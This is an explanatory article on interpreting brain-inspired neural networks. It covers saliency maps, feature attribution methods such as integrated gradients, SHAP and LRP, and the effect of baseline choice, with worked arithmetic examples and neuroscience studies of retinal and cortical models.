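# Explaining brain-inspired neural networks: saliency maps, feature attribution and counterfactuals

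## What brain-inspired models are and what an explanation can be about

Brain-inspired models, also known as NeuroAI models, are artificial neural networks with some tie to a real nervous system. Some have units that behave roughly like neurons. Others learn a task, such as recognising objects, and researchers compare their inner workings with activity in a brain performing the same task. Others learn directly from brain recordings. Neuroscientists use these models to test ideas about perception and language, and engineers use them to read signals from the brain or to steer machines. The models are hard to understand. A network may predict how a patch of cortex responds to a photograph without anyone knowing which parts of the photograph the prediction depends on. Researchers use explanation methods, most of them from machine learning, to find out.

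### Units, weights and brain signals

An artificial neural network consists of units, each holding a number. A unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative sums with zero. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones.

Suppose a unit has the weights 2 and −1 and receives the inputs 3 and 1. Its output is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes with each input, which is 2 for the first and −1 for the second. These are the same as the unit's weights. In a network with many layers, the gradient combines the weights along every path from input to output, and it usually changes when the input values change.

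Anyone with an artificial network's files can read every weight, but recordings from living brains are far coarser than this. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages at electrodes on the scalp. It follows changes within milliseconds, but each voltage sums the activity of a great many neurons, so the signal shows only roughly where the changes happened. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which lag behind neural activity by several seconds. It divides the brain into small blocks called voxels and gives one signal per block. In a typical experiment, described in *Neural Encoding and Decoding with Deep Learning for Dynamic Natural Vision* (Wen, Shi and colleagues, 2016), each voxel measured 3.5 millimetres on a side and the scanner took one reading every two seconds. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and no current imaging method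 comes close to the resolution needed to watch what they do, as *Will We Ever Have Conscious Machines?* points out.

### Three kinds of model

Networks built from neuron-like parts include spiking networks, whose units sum input over time and send a pulse when the total reaches a threshold, and liquid networks, whose units react faster or slower depending on their input. One liquid network that steers a car has a wiring scheme borrowed from a small worm. These models resemble a brain in their components, so building one doesn't require brain recordings.

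A task-trained network can resemble a brain even if its components are quite unbiological. Wen and colleagues took AlexNet, an eight-layer network that other researchers had trained to recognise objects in photographs. They ran video clips through it and showed the same clips to three volunteers, collecting 11.5 hours of fMRI from each. AlexNet's early layers correlated best with the early stages of visual cortex, and its later layers with higher stages. After the team retrained the output layer on 15 broad categories, the activity of the "face" unit rose and fell with that of the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces.

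In the same study, Wen and colleagues also fitted a model to recordings. For every voxel, they searched for the weighted sum of AlexNet units that best predicted the voxel's signal. The result is an encoding model, which predicts neural responses from a stimulus such as an image or a text. On clips not used for fitting, the average correlation between predicted and measured signals was between 0.4 and 0.6 in the visual areas. A single network can thus belong to two of these kinds at once, since AlexNet's own weights came from training on object recognition and only the weights in the final sums were fitted to brain recordings.

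A decoder does the reverse of an encoding model and predicts a stimulus, state or action from recorded brain signals. *fMRI2Face* (2026), for example, reconstructs videos of faces from fMRI. Because a decoder's input is brain activity, a map of which inputs mattered covers the brain rather than the picture. It therefore looks like a map of brain function, but it may not be one. Most decoders of vision run from response to stimulus, the opposite direction to both the brain and an encoding model. For this reason, *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2018) describes decoding as revealing "the products, not the process" of brain computation.

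### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

Three families of explanation apply to all these models. A saliency map shows the gradient of a model's output with respect to each input feature. A feature attribution scores how much each input feature, or each unit inside the network, contributes to an output. A counterfactual explanation is an input changed as little as possible to make the model give a chosen different output. Saliency maps and feature attributions usually appear as heat maps, which colour each part of the input by its score.

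*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two properties of explanations that people often confuse. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computes, and plausibility is the degree to which it convinces people. Heat maps are easy to like, so people may find them convincing even when they are not faithful.

Their example is a fictional system that answers questions and colours words in a text, supposedly to show what it relied on. It colours random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. People make better decisions with this system than without it, because coloured punctuation looks silly and leads them to distrust the wrong answers. Yet the colours have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. Conversely, if a network has learned to recognise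 ships by the water around them, a faithful heat map highlights the water and looks like a mistake.

Asking people whether a map looks right therefore cannot test its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could judge faithfulness would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Experiments also support separating plausibility from faithfulness. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) compares training methods that use explanations to steer a network away from misleading shortcuts in its data. Two of the methods made the maps more plausible fairly reliably but improved their faithfulness less consistently. Another made the network more robust to a change in the shortcut but its maps less faithful.

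Perfect faithfulness is probably out of reach, since any short account of a large network leaves something out. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to measure how faithful explanations are for particular models, tasks and inputs. There is no settled way to do this, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and can disagree, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

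### The model, the data and the brain

A person looking at a heat map may want to know about the computation inside the model, the statistics of the data, or the mechanism of the brain. Faithfulness concerns only the first. Even in very simple cases, an explanation can be right about one of these and wrong about another.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a linear model on health records from 25,535 people to predict who would die within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI). They then applied two versions of one attribution method. The version that breaks the correlations between features gave BMI a score of zero. The version that keeps them gave BMI a nonzero score, because BMI is correlated with waist circumference, which the model does use.

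Both scores are correct, the zero as a description of the model and the positive score as a description of the data, and Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on the purpose. In a second test, they built a model of loan defaults and changed hypothetical applicants' highest-scoring features to the average. Changing the features ranked highest by the model-true scores lowered the predicted risk much faster, which is what a rejected applicant would care about. In a third test, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group. The data-true scores found more of the 40, so a biologist looking for genes to study would prefer them, although they also give credit to genes that are only correlated with a causal one.

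That caveat separates claims about the data from claims about the mechanism. *Trading places*, an essay in The Transmitter on prediction and explanation, illustrates this with L-DOPA, a drug that eases the symptoms of Parkinson's disease by raising dopamine levels. The drug can also cause headaches, so an algorithm might well predict a patient's improvement from the headaches, and an attribution method would then correctly report that the algorithm relies on them. But treating the headaches with a painkiller would not change the improvement. Learning about a mechanism requires intervening on the system itself, and computing an explanation from a fitted model does not intervene on the brain.

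A heat map from an encoding model can be read in all three ways at once. *Transformer brain encoders explain human high-level visual responses* (Adeli, Sun and Kriegeskorte, 2025) describes a model that cuts a photograph into a grid of 31 by 31 patches and passes them through a large vision network whose weights stay fixed. For each brain region, the model learns a rule that scores every patch for relevance. It averages the patches, weighted by their scores, and predicts the region's fMRI responses from that average. The scores, laid over the photograph, form a heat map. For the occipital face area in the right hemisphere, another face-selective region, the bright patches are consistently on faces, especially faces on the left side of the picture.

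The map can be read as a statement about the model, namely that its prediction for this region draws mostly on the patches with faces. This is the safest reading because the scores are actual quantities in the calculation, and Adeli and colleagues call their approach "inherently more interpretable" for that reason. The reading still needs to be checked, because the fixed vision network has 12 layers that mix information between patches, so what the model takes from a face patch may include something about the shoulders or the room. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against accepting claims of inherent interpretability without testing them, and they cite attention, the type of relevance score used here, as a case where later work raised doubts.

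The map could also describe the data, by showing that the patches with faces in these photographs carry information about how the region responds. That is likely true, but the dark patches are harder to interpret. People in photographs have bodies as well as faces, and if both predict the response about equally well, the model may learn to rely on only one. A dark patch then shows only that the model can predict the response without it.

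The strongest interpretation of the map is that it shows what happens in the brain, where visual information from the face travels to the occipital face area and the rest does not. Adeli and colleagues propose something close to this when they offer their model as a candidate for how the brain routes visual information. Some evidence supports them. For a part of early visual cortex that should respond to the lower right of the visual field, the heat map highlights the lower right of every picture, whatever the picture contains. The model also predicts responses better than competing models. For the first volunteer, it accounts for 60% of the explainable variation in responses, compared with 56% for an ordinary linear regression with about thirty times as many parameters.

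However, the two models predict the same brain almost equally well despite routing information quite differently, so accuracy alone gives only modest support to one routing scheme over the other. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* gives a more specific reason for caution. It describes networks fitted to the responses of face, word, body and place areas. Some of these networks never saw their area's preferred category during training, yet most of those still preferred it afterwards. A face area may therefore respond to general shape features that are common in faces. The heat map would highlight the face whether the area responds to those features or to faces as such.

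### Two meanings of interpretability

The first and last readings differ in much the same way as the aims of AI and neuroscience research. Kar, Kornblith and Fedorenko (2022), in *Interpretability of artificial neural network models in artificial Intelligence vs. neuroscience*, point out that the two fields mean different things by "interpretability". In AI, a network is interpretable to the extent that people understand how its components contribute to its output. In neuroscience, its components must also correspond to something neuroscientists recognise, such as a brain area or a known type of feedback connection.

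A network can meet one standard and fail the other. Engineers might trace every step of an image classifier and find that half of its layers match nothing in the visual system. Each layer of another model might match a brain area even though no one understands the calculation inside the layers. Kar and colleagues conclude that the two efforts can proceed in parallel but independently, even where they share techniques such as feature attribution.

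Others see more common ground. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) applies the vision scientist David Marr's framework for studying brains to artificial networks. Marr distinguished three levels: the problem a system solves, the steps by which it solves it, and the physical parts that carry out those steps. A cash register, for example, solves the problem of addition. It may add digits from right to left and carry, using either gears or transistors. If brains and networks can share the first two levels while differing in the third, a comparison between them does not require every unit to stand for a neuron.

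The tools also overlap. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) observes that linear probes, which test whether a simple classifier can read some property from a network's internal activity, are essentially the same method as the pattern analysis that neuroscientists apply to voxels. But *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) notes that neuroscientists devote much of their effort to noise and scarce data, which people who study artificial networks hardly face. These views are easier to reconcile than they first appear, because Kar and colleagues are talking mainly about goals, while the multilevel approach is mainly about methods. Researchers can use the same method for two goals, but an answer to one is not necessarily an answer to the other.

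Philosophers have raised a more basic worry, that a network nobody understands cannot explain the brain. Thompson, in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, discusses an example from hearing research. Scientists used to build models by hand to test whether a brain region codes the pitch content of a sound, its timing, or both together. If such a model predicted the region's responses well, they had learned something about the code. Suppose that a network trained to classify sounds predicts the responses better than any of the handmade models. Its features came from training, not from a hypothesis, so the critic says that scientists now have both a network and a brain region they don't understand.

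Thompson replies that whether something counts as a black box depends on what one wants to know. Every parameter of the network can be inspected, and further research can make the network more intelligible, which is less true of the auditory cortex. That seems right, but it addresses only half of the difficulty. Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues, in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, distinguish understanding a deep neural network (DNN) from understanding how the network maps onto the brain. In most encoding models the mapping is a regression, chosen because it predicts well. A saliency map computed through that regression can show which sounds or pixels change the predicted response without showing whether any unit in the network corresponds to anything in the cortex.

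## Saliency maps: what a gradient measures

A saliency map is the simplest kind of explanation to compute, because it needs only the model and one input, such as a photograph. For a photograph with pixels x₁ to xₙ, the map is the gradient of the model's output f at that photograph, with one partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ for each pixel. Each output of the network has its own map.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied this idea to large image classifiers. They started from a linear model, where the score for a class such as "dog" is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of a weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but near any image I₀ its class score S is approximately linear: S(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w is the gradient of S at I₀. They therefore used the gradient in place of the weights, computing it with a single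 backward pass through the network.

For colour photographs, Simonyan and colleagues kept only the largest absolute value of the gradient among a pixel's colour channels, so their maps show the strength of an effect but not its direction. Losing the direction matters little when the aim is to find a dog, but in a map of a neuron it would erase the difference between a cell that responds to light and one that responds to darkness.

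The gradient points in the direction of the small change that would raise the output most. It doesn't show how much each input contributed to the output. Suppose f = x₁ × x₂, with inputs 3 and 1. The output is 3, and the gradient is 1 for the first input and 3 for the second. Adding 0.1 to the first input raises the output to 3.1, while adding 0.1 to the second raises it to 3.3. The map therefore marks the second input as three times as important, but this means only that the output is three times as sensitive to it.

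### Saturation

The difference between sensitivity and contribution is clearest when an output has reached a ceiling. The function f(x) = min(x, 1) rises with x until it reaches 1 and then stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, since moving x to 1.9 or 2.1 leaves the output at 1. Yet removing x by setting it to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. The zero gradient correctly describes the effect of small changes, but it doesn't mean that the model ignores x.

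A saliency map computed from a class's probability can be almost blank when the classifier is confident. With two classes, the derivative of the probability p with respect to the class's own score is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when p is 0.99. Using the raw score instead, as Simonyan and colleagues did, avoids this saturation at the output, although units inside the network can still saturate.

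An alternative is to remove parts of the input and measure how the output changes. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, did this by covering portions of an image and recording the classifier's output. In the example above, this kind of test finds the full drop of 1. But removing inputs one at a time can also miss inputs that matter. If f = min(x₁ + x₂, 1) and both inputs are 1, removing either one leaves the output at 1, and only removing both lowers it. Integrated gradients, a feature attribution method, instead averages the gradient along a path from a baseline to the input.

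### SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM

Raw saliency maps of photographs tend to look grainy, and three popular methods change the calculation to get cleaner pictures.

SmoothGrad makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, and averages their saliency maps. In the saturation example, noise with a standard deviation of 1 pushes x below 1 in about 16% of the copies. The gradient is 1 in those copies and 0 in the rest, so SmoothGrad gives about 0.16. With a standard deviation of 0.25, it gives practically 0. SmoothGrad measures the gradient of a blurred version of the model, and the user sets the amount of blur by choosing the standard deviation.

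Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass. In a network whose units replace negative sums with zero, the true gradient passes a signal back through a unit only if the unit's input was positive. Simonyan and colleagues showed that DeconvNet, an earlier visualisation method by Zeiler and Fergus, instead passes the signal back only if the signal itself is positive. Guided backpropagation passes it back only if both the input and the signal are positive.

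| Unit's input | Signal coming back | Gradient passes | DeconvNet passes | Guided backpropagation passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Discarding the negative signals gives sharp outlines, but the result is generally no longer the derivative of the output. Randomization tests scramble the network's weights and check whether the picture changes, which shows how much the picture still depends on what the network has learned.

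Grad-CAM works on a late layer, usually the last convolutional one, where the units form a stack of coarse grids. Each grid responds to some feature at different positions in the image. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to get its weight. It then multiplies each grid's activity by its weight, adds the grids together and sets negative totals to zero. If two grids have weights of 0.5 and −0.2 and activities of 4 and 5 at some position, the score there is 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 5 = 1. Because it multiplies gradient by activity, Grad-CAM is closer to a feature attribution than to a sensitivity map. Its maps are blurry because late layers have few positions.

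### The receptive field as a gradient

Neuroscientists were making similar maps long before deep networks existed. A visual neuron's receptive field is the pattern of light it responds to, such as a bright spot with a dark surround. The standard way to formalise it is the linear-nonlinear (LN) model, r = g(w·x), which works like a single artificial unit. The filter w holds the weights, and a rising curve g turns the weighted sum of the image x into the firing rate r. Because the filter has one weight for each pixel, it can be viewed as a picture, which makes these models easy to interpret, as Virgili and Marre (2025) explain in *Retinal processing of natural scenes*.

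The gradient of this model is g′(w·x)w, where g′ is the slope of the curve. The slope is a single number for the whole image, and it is never negative because g never falls. If the weights are 2 and −1, and g squares positive sums and turns negative ones into zero, then inputs of 3 and 1 give a sum of 5, a slope of 10 and a gradient of (20, −10). Inputs of 1 and 1 give a sum of 1, a slope of 2 and a gradient of (4, −2). Changing the image can make the map stronger or fainter, or make it vanish where the curve is flat, but it can't change the map's shape or flip its sign, so one receptive field describes the cell's sensitivity for every image.

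Experimenters usually find the filter by showing the cell random noise and averaging the patterns that came just before a spike, which gives the spike-triggered average. *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* (2026) derives that this average is proportional to w when the noise is Gaussian and white and g is rising. The method fails for a cell that responds equally to a pattern and its negative, because the two cancel in the average. For a model cell of this type, the paper reports a correlation of only 0.061 between the average and the true filter. The direction in which the spike-triggering patterns had an unusual spread matched the filter with a correlation of 0.989.

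With Gaussian noise, the spike-triggered average is proportional to the cell's gradient averaged over all the noise patterns. If extra light raises a cell's response in some scenes and lowers it in others, the two effects can nearly cancel in this average. Detecting the reversal requires measuring the gradient one image at a time.

### Measuring the gradient of a living cell

Goldin, Lefebvre and colleagues did this in retinal ganglion cells, which carry the retina's output to the brain (*Context-dependent selectivity to natural images in the retina*, 2022). They placed isolated retinas from mice and axolotls, a kind of salamander, on a grid of 252 electrodes and flashed natural images for 300 milliseconds each. They added faint random checkerboards to some images, using a different one each time. The checkerboards' contrast was 12.5% of the maximum for mice and about 3% for axolotls, enough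 to change a responsive cell's firing by roughly 1.5 spikes per second.

For every cell and image, Goldin and colleagues averaged the checkerboards, weighting each by the number of spikes it evoked. They call the result a local spike-triggered average. A checkerboard with just two squares shows why it estimates the gradient. Suppose a cell fires 10 spikes to the plain image, gains 2 if the left square gets brighter and loses 1 if the right square does, with the reverse effects for darkening. The four possible checkerboards then evoke these responses:

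| Left square | Right square | Spikes |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 11 |
| +1 | −1 | 13 |
| −1 | +1 | 7 |
| −1 | −1 | 9 |

The weighted average is (11 + 13 − 7 − 9)/4 = 2 for the left square and (11 − 13 + 7 − 9)/4 = −1 for the right. These are the two rates of change. The 10 spikes in response to the plain image cancel out because each square is bright as often as it is dark.

The team obtained usable maps for 443 of 634 mouse cells and 48 of 50 axolotl cells. Most cells kept the same polarity on every image, either ON (more light raises firing) or OFF (less light raises it). But about 14% of the mouse cells and 17% of the axolotl cells were ON for one image and OFF for another. In some cells the sensitive region also moved. Adaptation to overall brightness cannot explain the reversals, because all the images had the same average luminance and contrast and the team showed them in mixed order.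 The true share of reversing cells may be higher, since the team tested each mouse cell with only seven or eight reference images and each axolotl cell with only four.

An earlier deep network fitted to retinal recordings also showed gradients that changed polarity with the scene, but those gradients came only from the model. Goldin and colleagues could compare model and cell directly. They fitted an LN model and a small convolutional network to the cells' responses to ordinary images, without checkerboards. The network had two layers, and all cells shared the first layer's four filters. On new images, the network accounted for 60% of the explainable variation in the reversing mouse cells, compared with 43% for the LN model. In axolotls, the figures were 73% and 48%.

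They then computed each model's gradient at the reference images, which neither model had seen in training, and compared it with the measured map. The LN model's gradient necessarily had the same shape for every image. The network's gradients changed polarity along with the measured maps and matched them better than the LN model's did. The improvement was highly significant in mice and narrowly significant in axolotls. The comparison is small, with 57 maps from mice and 26 from axolotls, but demanding, because the network was not trained to produce the right gradients.

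The reversals may come from mixed inputs. Each of the network's first-layer filters was either ON or OFF, much like the bipolar cells that feed ganglion cells in a real retina, and the reversing cells received input from both kinds. In a simplified version, let s be the brightness of a patch relative to grey. An ON unit outputs s when s is positive, and an OFF unit outputs −s when s is negative. A cell that adds the two has a gradient of +1 on a bright patch and −1 on a dark one. Removing the ON filters from the network eliminated the reversals.

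To test the same idea in tissue, the researchers applied L-AP4, a drug that blocks the signal from photoreceptors to ON bipolar cells, and examined 26 reversing cells from three mouse retinas. After the drug, only 4% of the ON maps remained, compared with 26% of the OFF maps. Goldin and colleagues attribute the loss of so many OFF maps to the long recordings, during which cells gradually lose sensitivity. This loss makes the result less clean, but the difference between ON and OFF is significant and in the direction the network predicted.

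The cells whose preference flips from scene to scene do so according to a rule. The team used the network to compute gradients for 2,910 images and found that, for these reversing cells, the gradients pointed away from uniform grey, towards brighter for bright patches and darker for dark ones, as would be expected of cells that measure local contrast. A contrast formula with seven parameters reproduced 79% of the variance in the network's predictions for these mouse cells. When the researchers showed photographic negatives to another group of retinas, 57% of the reversing cells reliably switched polarity. A single saliency map could not have revealed the rule because it shows only a preference for more light or less.

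Höfling, Szatko and colleagues (2024), in *A chromatic feature detector in the retina signals visual context changes*, came across the same structure using a different approach. They trained a convolutional network on recordings of mouse ganglion cells responding to natural films, then used its gradient to adjust a stimulus step by step, looking for the one that would excite each cell most. For cells with both ON and OFF responses, the search could end at either a bright or a dark stimulus, depending partly on where it started.

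### When a good fit gives a good gradient

The retina was a favourable place for this test. Its circuit is shallow, and the network's two layers roughly match the circuit's stages. The network learned its filters from the recorded cells and predicted their responses well. The checkerboards were faint enough that the stimuli stayed close to the natural images used in training. Virgili and Marre, who both worked on the Goldin study, note that models are often less accurate on stimuli unlike their training data, and they consider measured gradients a necessary complement to model gradients.

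Even in the retina, a network may have the correct gradient but the wrong mechanism. Raval, Oaks-Leaf and colleagues (2026), in *Origin and functional impact of early nonlinearities in primate retina*, made similar measurements in macaques, adding random patterns to a disc with one dark half and one bright half. The receptive fields of ganglion cells shifted with the arrangement of the disc, as did those of horizontal cells, which receive input from cones, the photoreceptors used in daylight. The horizontal cells' fields moved towards the dark half. Adjusting the patterns to cancel the cones' expected adaptation substantially reduced the shifts in both cell types. The researchers did not compare these maps with a network's gradient, but a network without an adapting photoreceptor stage could reproduce such a shift only by placing its cause elsewhere in the circuit.

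Virgili and Marre describe a real case of this error. A deep network correctly predicted how ganglion cells respond when a flash is missing from a regular series, but its components suggested that the response came from bipolar cells with different timing converging on one ganglion cell. Later work traced the key step to inhibitory synapses from another cell type, which weaken with use.

Cortex is a harder case, with many more stages between the image and the neuron. In *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex*, Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2023) fitted networks to neurons in V4, a middle stage of the macaque visual system. They used each network's gradient to make two slightly altered versions of each natural image, one meant to raise the neuron's response and one meant to lower it. The changes averaged 0.04 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. In later recording sessions, the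 first versions raised responses by 83.6% on average and the second lowered them by 33.2%. This is good evidence that the gradients correctly predicted which changes would raise or lower a response. The test is weaker than Goldin's in one respect, because it checks one upward and one downward path per image rather than the whole map of sensitivities.

Results for fMRI models are less encouraging. In *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) fitted encoding models based on 14 pretrained image networks to face, body and place areas in four people. The models predicted responses about equally well. Yet a model's gradient could be used to compute image changes too small for people to notice that pushed its prediction for a face far outside the normal range. Shuffled noise of the same strength had almost no effect. Changes computed from one standard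 model also tended to fail on models with a different architecture. If two models have different gradients at the same image, at most one of them can match the brain's gradient.

Equally accurate models can disagree in this way because photographs include only some of the possible changes to an image. Suppose that two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are always equal in the training data. Then f = x₁ and f = 10x₁ − 9x₂ make identical predictions on that data, but their gradients are (1, 0) and (10, −9). Raising x₁ by 0.1 and lowering x₂ by 0.1 changes the first prediction by 0.1 and the second by 1.9. A saliency map of either model would look like a finding, even though both models fit the training data equally well.

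McNeal and Ratan Murty treat the models' sensitivity as a defect because brain responses are stable under small, irrelevant changes. Cowley's experiment gives some reason to doubt this, since subtle but well-chosen image changes strongly altered the responses of real V4 neurons. Nobody had shown the fMRI models' altered images to a brain, so the models' sensitivity alone does not prove them wrong. The disagreement between models is the more serious problem. Networks trained to resist such perturbations did better here, as their gradients produced more meaningful changes that carried over to other models. They are therefore the more promising source of saliency maps, though this evidence only compares models with each other.

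A better fit does not guarantee better predictions about interventions either. In *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues (2026) fitted networks to recordings from six areas of cortex in mice that had learned to lick a spout after a whisker was touched. One network was constrained to resemble cortical wiring, so each neuron either only excited or only inhibited others, and inhibitory neurons acted only within their own area. A standard network matched the unperturbed recordings more closely. But when the experimenters switched off an area with light, the standard network's prediction of the change in licking was off by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 16 for the constrained network.

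Sourmpis and colleagues propose using the gradients of the better network to choose which neurons to stimulate in a living animal. These gradients are taken with respect to the current entering each neuron, not the pixels of an image, and spiking units require a surrogate gradient. In a simulation where a fitted network stood in for the mouse, stimulating the 20 neurons with the highest gradients increased jaw movement, and stimulating those with the lowest reduced it.

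## Feature attribution: dividing a response among its inputs

A gradient shows how much an output would change if an input moved slightly. Feature attribution instead divides the model's actual output among its inputs. This is easy in a linear model, where each input contributes its weight times its value. For example, a unit with weights 2 and −1 and inputs 3 and 1 has an output of 5. Its sensitivities are the weights, 2 and −1, while its attributions are 2 × 3 = 6 and −1 × 1 = −1, which add up to the output.

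A nonlinear model has no fixed weight to multiply each input by. The gradient times input method uses the gradient at the input instead, but its scores need not add up to the output. Suppose f = x₁ × x₂ and both inputs are 1, so the output is 1. Both gradients are also 1, so each input scores 1 and the total is twice the output. Deleting the inputs one at a time also gives a total of 2, because setting either to 0 removes the whole output. Where the output has saturated, the gradient is 0, so gradient times input gives a score of 0.

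### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, get around both problems by comparing the input with a baseline, such as a black image. They move from the baseline to the input in a straight line, average each feature's gradient along the way, and multiply the average by the distance that feature has moved:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

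Here x is the input, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. These integrated gradients are complete, which means that they add up to f(x) − f(x′). The proof takes two lines, with g(α) standing for the output at point α on the line:

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ, by the chain rule.

f(x) − f(x′) = g(1) − g(0) = ∫₀¹ g′(α) dα = Σᵢ IGᵢ(x).

For the product x₁ × x₂ with a baseline of (0, 0), the line runs through the points (α, α), where the gradient for x₁ is α. This gradient averages 1/2 along the line, and x₁ changes by 1, so x₁ gets 1/2. By the same calculation, x₂ also gets 1/2.

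| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Deleting one input at a time | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the inputs. If x₁ rises from 0 to 1 before x₂ does, the output stays at 0 until x₂ rises, so x₂ gets the whole attribution. This division is just as complete as the even split. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line, which is a sensible convention, because it is the simplest path and gives equal scores to inputs that have equal values and interchangeable roles.

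### DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and SHAP

DeepLIFT also uses a baseline, but it works through the network unit by unit. It runs the network on the baseline and the input and records how much each unit changes. It then divides the change in a unit's output by the change in its weighted sum, and uses this ratio where a gradient calculation would use the slope. For example, a unit that replaces negative sums with zero has a slope of 0 at a sum of −1. If its sum at the baseline was 1, its output has fallen by 1 while its sum has fallen by 2, so the ratio is 1/2 and the unit's contribution doesn't vanish.

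Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and passes it back one layer at a time. Under the basic rule, each unit divides its score among its inputs in proportion to their terms in its weighted sum. In the linear unit above, the terms are 6 and −1 and the sum is 5, so the inputs receive 6/5 and −1/5 of the score. If positive and negative terms nearly cancel, the sum is close to zero and the shares become very large. Practical versions therefore add a small number to the sum before dividing by it, or handle positive and negative terms separately.

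SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint project. SHAP switches the features one at a time from their baseline values to their actual values and records how the output changes at each step. A feature's score is the average change in output when that feature is switched, taken over all possible orders. SHAP usually also averages over many baselines taken from the training data. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has too many possible orders to try them all, so in practice the software approximates the scores.

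These methods can disagree even on simple functions. One example is f = min(x₁, x₂), with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients assign the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller input all along the straight line from the baseline. Shapley averaging assigns 1/2 to each input, because the output rises only when the second input is changed from zero, and each input is second in half of the orderings. Sundararajan and colleagues write that preferring one answer here seems "somewhat subjective".

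DeepLIFT and LRP can give different attributions to two networks that compute exactly the same function, because both methods depend on how a network breaks its calculation into steps. This is a flaw for someone auditing a model's behaviour, but less clearly so for a neuroscientist, who may regard two circuits with the same responses but different wiring as different hypotheses about the brain.

### The choice of baseline

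The attribution for f(x) = min(x, 1) at x = 2 depends on the baseline. With a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path from the baseline to the input and 0 over the second half. Multiplying the average gradient, 1/2, by the change in x, 2, gives an attribution of 1. With a baseline of 1, the output is 1 at both the baseline and the input, so the attribution is 0. Both results are correct, so a map is ambiguous without its baseline.

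For object recognition, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image as the baseline, since a classifier's scores for it are near zero. But black is not neutral for a visual neuron. For example, a model OFF cell might take two pixels as input, with brightness b₁ and b₂ between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and fire 10 × (1 − b₁ − b₂) spikes, or none if that number is negative. This cell is silent when both pixels are grey (0.5), but fires 5 spikes when the first turns black and the second stays grey.

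| Baseline | Response to baseline | Attribution to black pixel | Attribution to grey pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey screen | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Black screen | 10 | 0 | −5 |

With a grey screen as the baseline, the black pixel accounts for all 5 spikes. With a black screen as the baseline, the grey pixel gets −5 for lowering the response from 10 to 5. The black pixel gets 0, even though it made the cell fire, because it doesn't differ from the baseline.

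### The choice of coordinates

An attribution also depends on how one describes the input. The product x₁ × x₂ equals m² − d², where m is the mean of the two inputs and d is half their difference. With inputs of 3 and 1 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients assigns 1.5 to each input. If the same inputs are described by m = 2 and d = 1, the method assigns 4 to m and −1 to d. Both sets of attributions add up to the output of 3.

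This freedom is useful for brain signals, which people rarely interpret one time point at a time. In *Time series saliency maps*, Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025) express a signal in other coordinates, such as its frequencies. They convert these back into a signal for the model and integrate the gradient over the new coordinates. The conversion has to be reversible and differentiable. The paper's title uses "saliency maps" to mean attributions.

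Their test case is a small, hand-built network that distinguishes waves of about 1 Hz from waves of about 4 Hz. One of its filters passes frequencies below 2.5 Hz and the other passes those above. Attribution over time points highlights moments that recur with the wave, which reveals little about how the network tells the two apart. Attribution over frequencies assigns the whole score to 1 Hz for the slow wave and to 4 Hz for the fast one, which matches the known mechanism. For a simple network of this kind and a pure wave, Kechris and colleagues derive that the score is the wave's amplitude times the filter's gain at that frequency, divided by π.

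They also examined a network that detects epileptic seizures in EEG. Independent component analysis splits mixed scalp signals into sources as statistically independent as possible. In the recording they present, the network's decision depended mainly on the component with most of the seizure activity, a rhythm of about 4.5 Hz, and very little on the components with muscle interference. Keeping only the highest-scoring component changed the predicted seizure probability by 0.07 on average, compared with 0.44 when they kept only a randomly chosen one.

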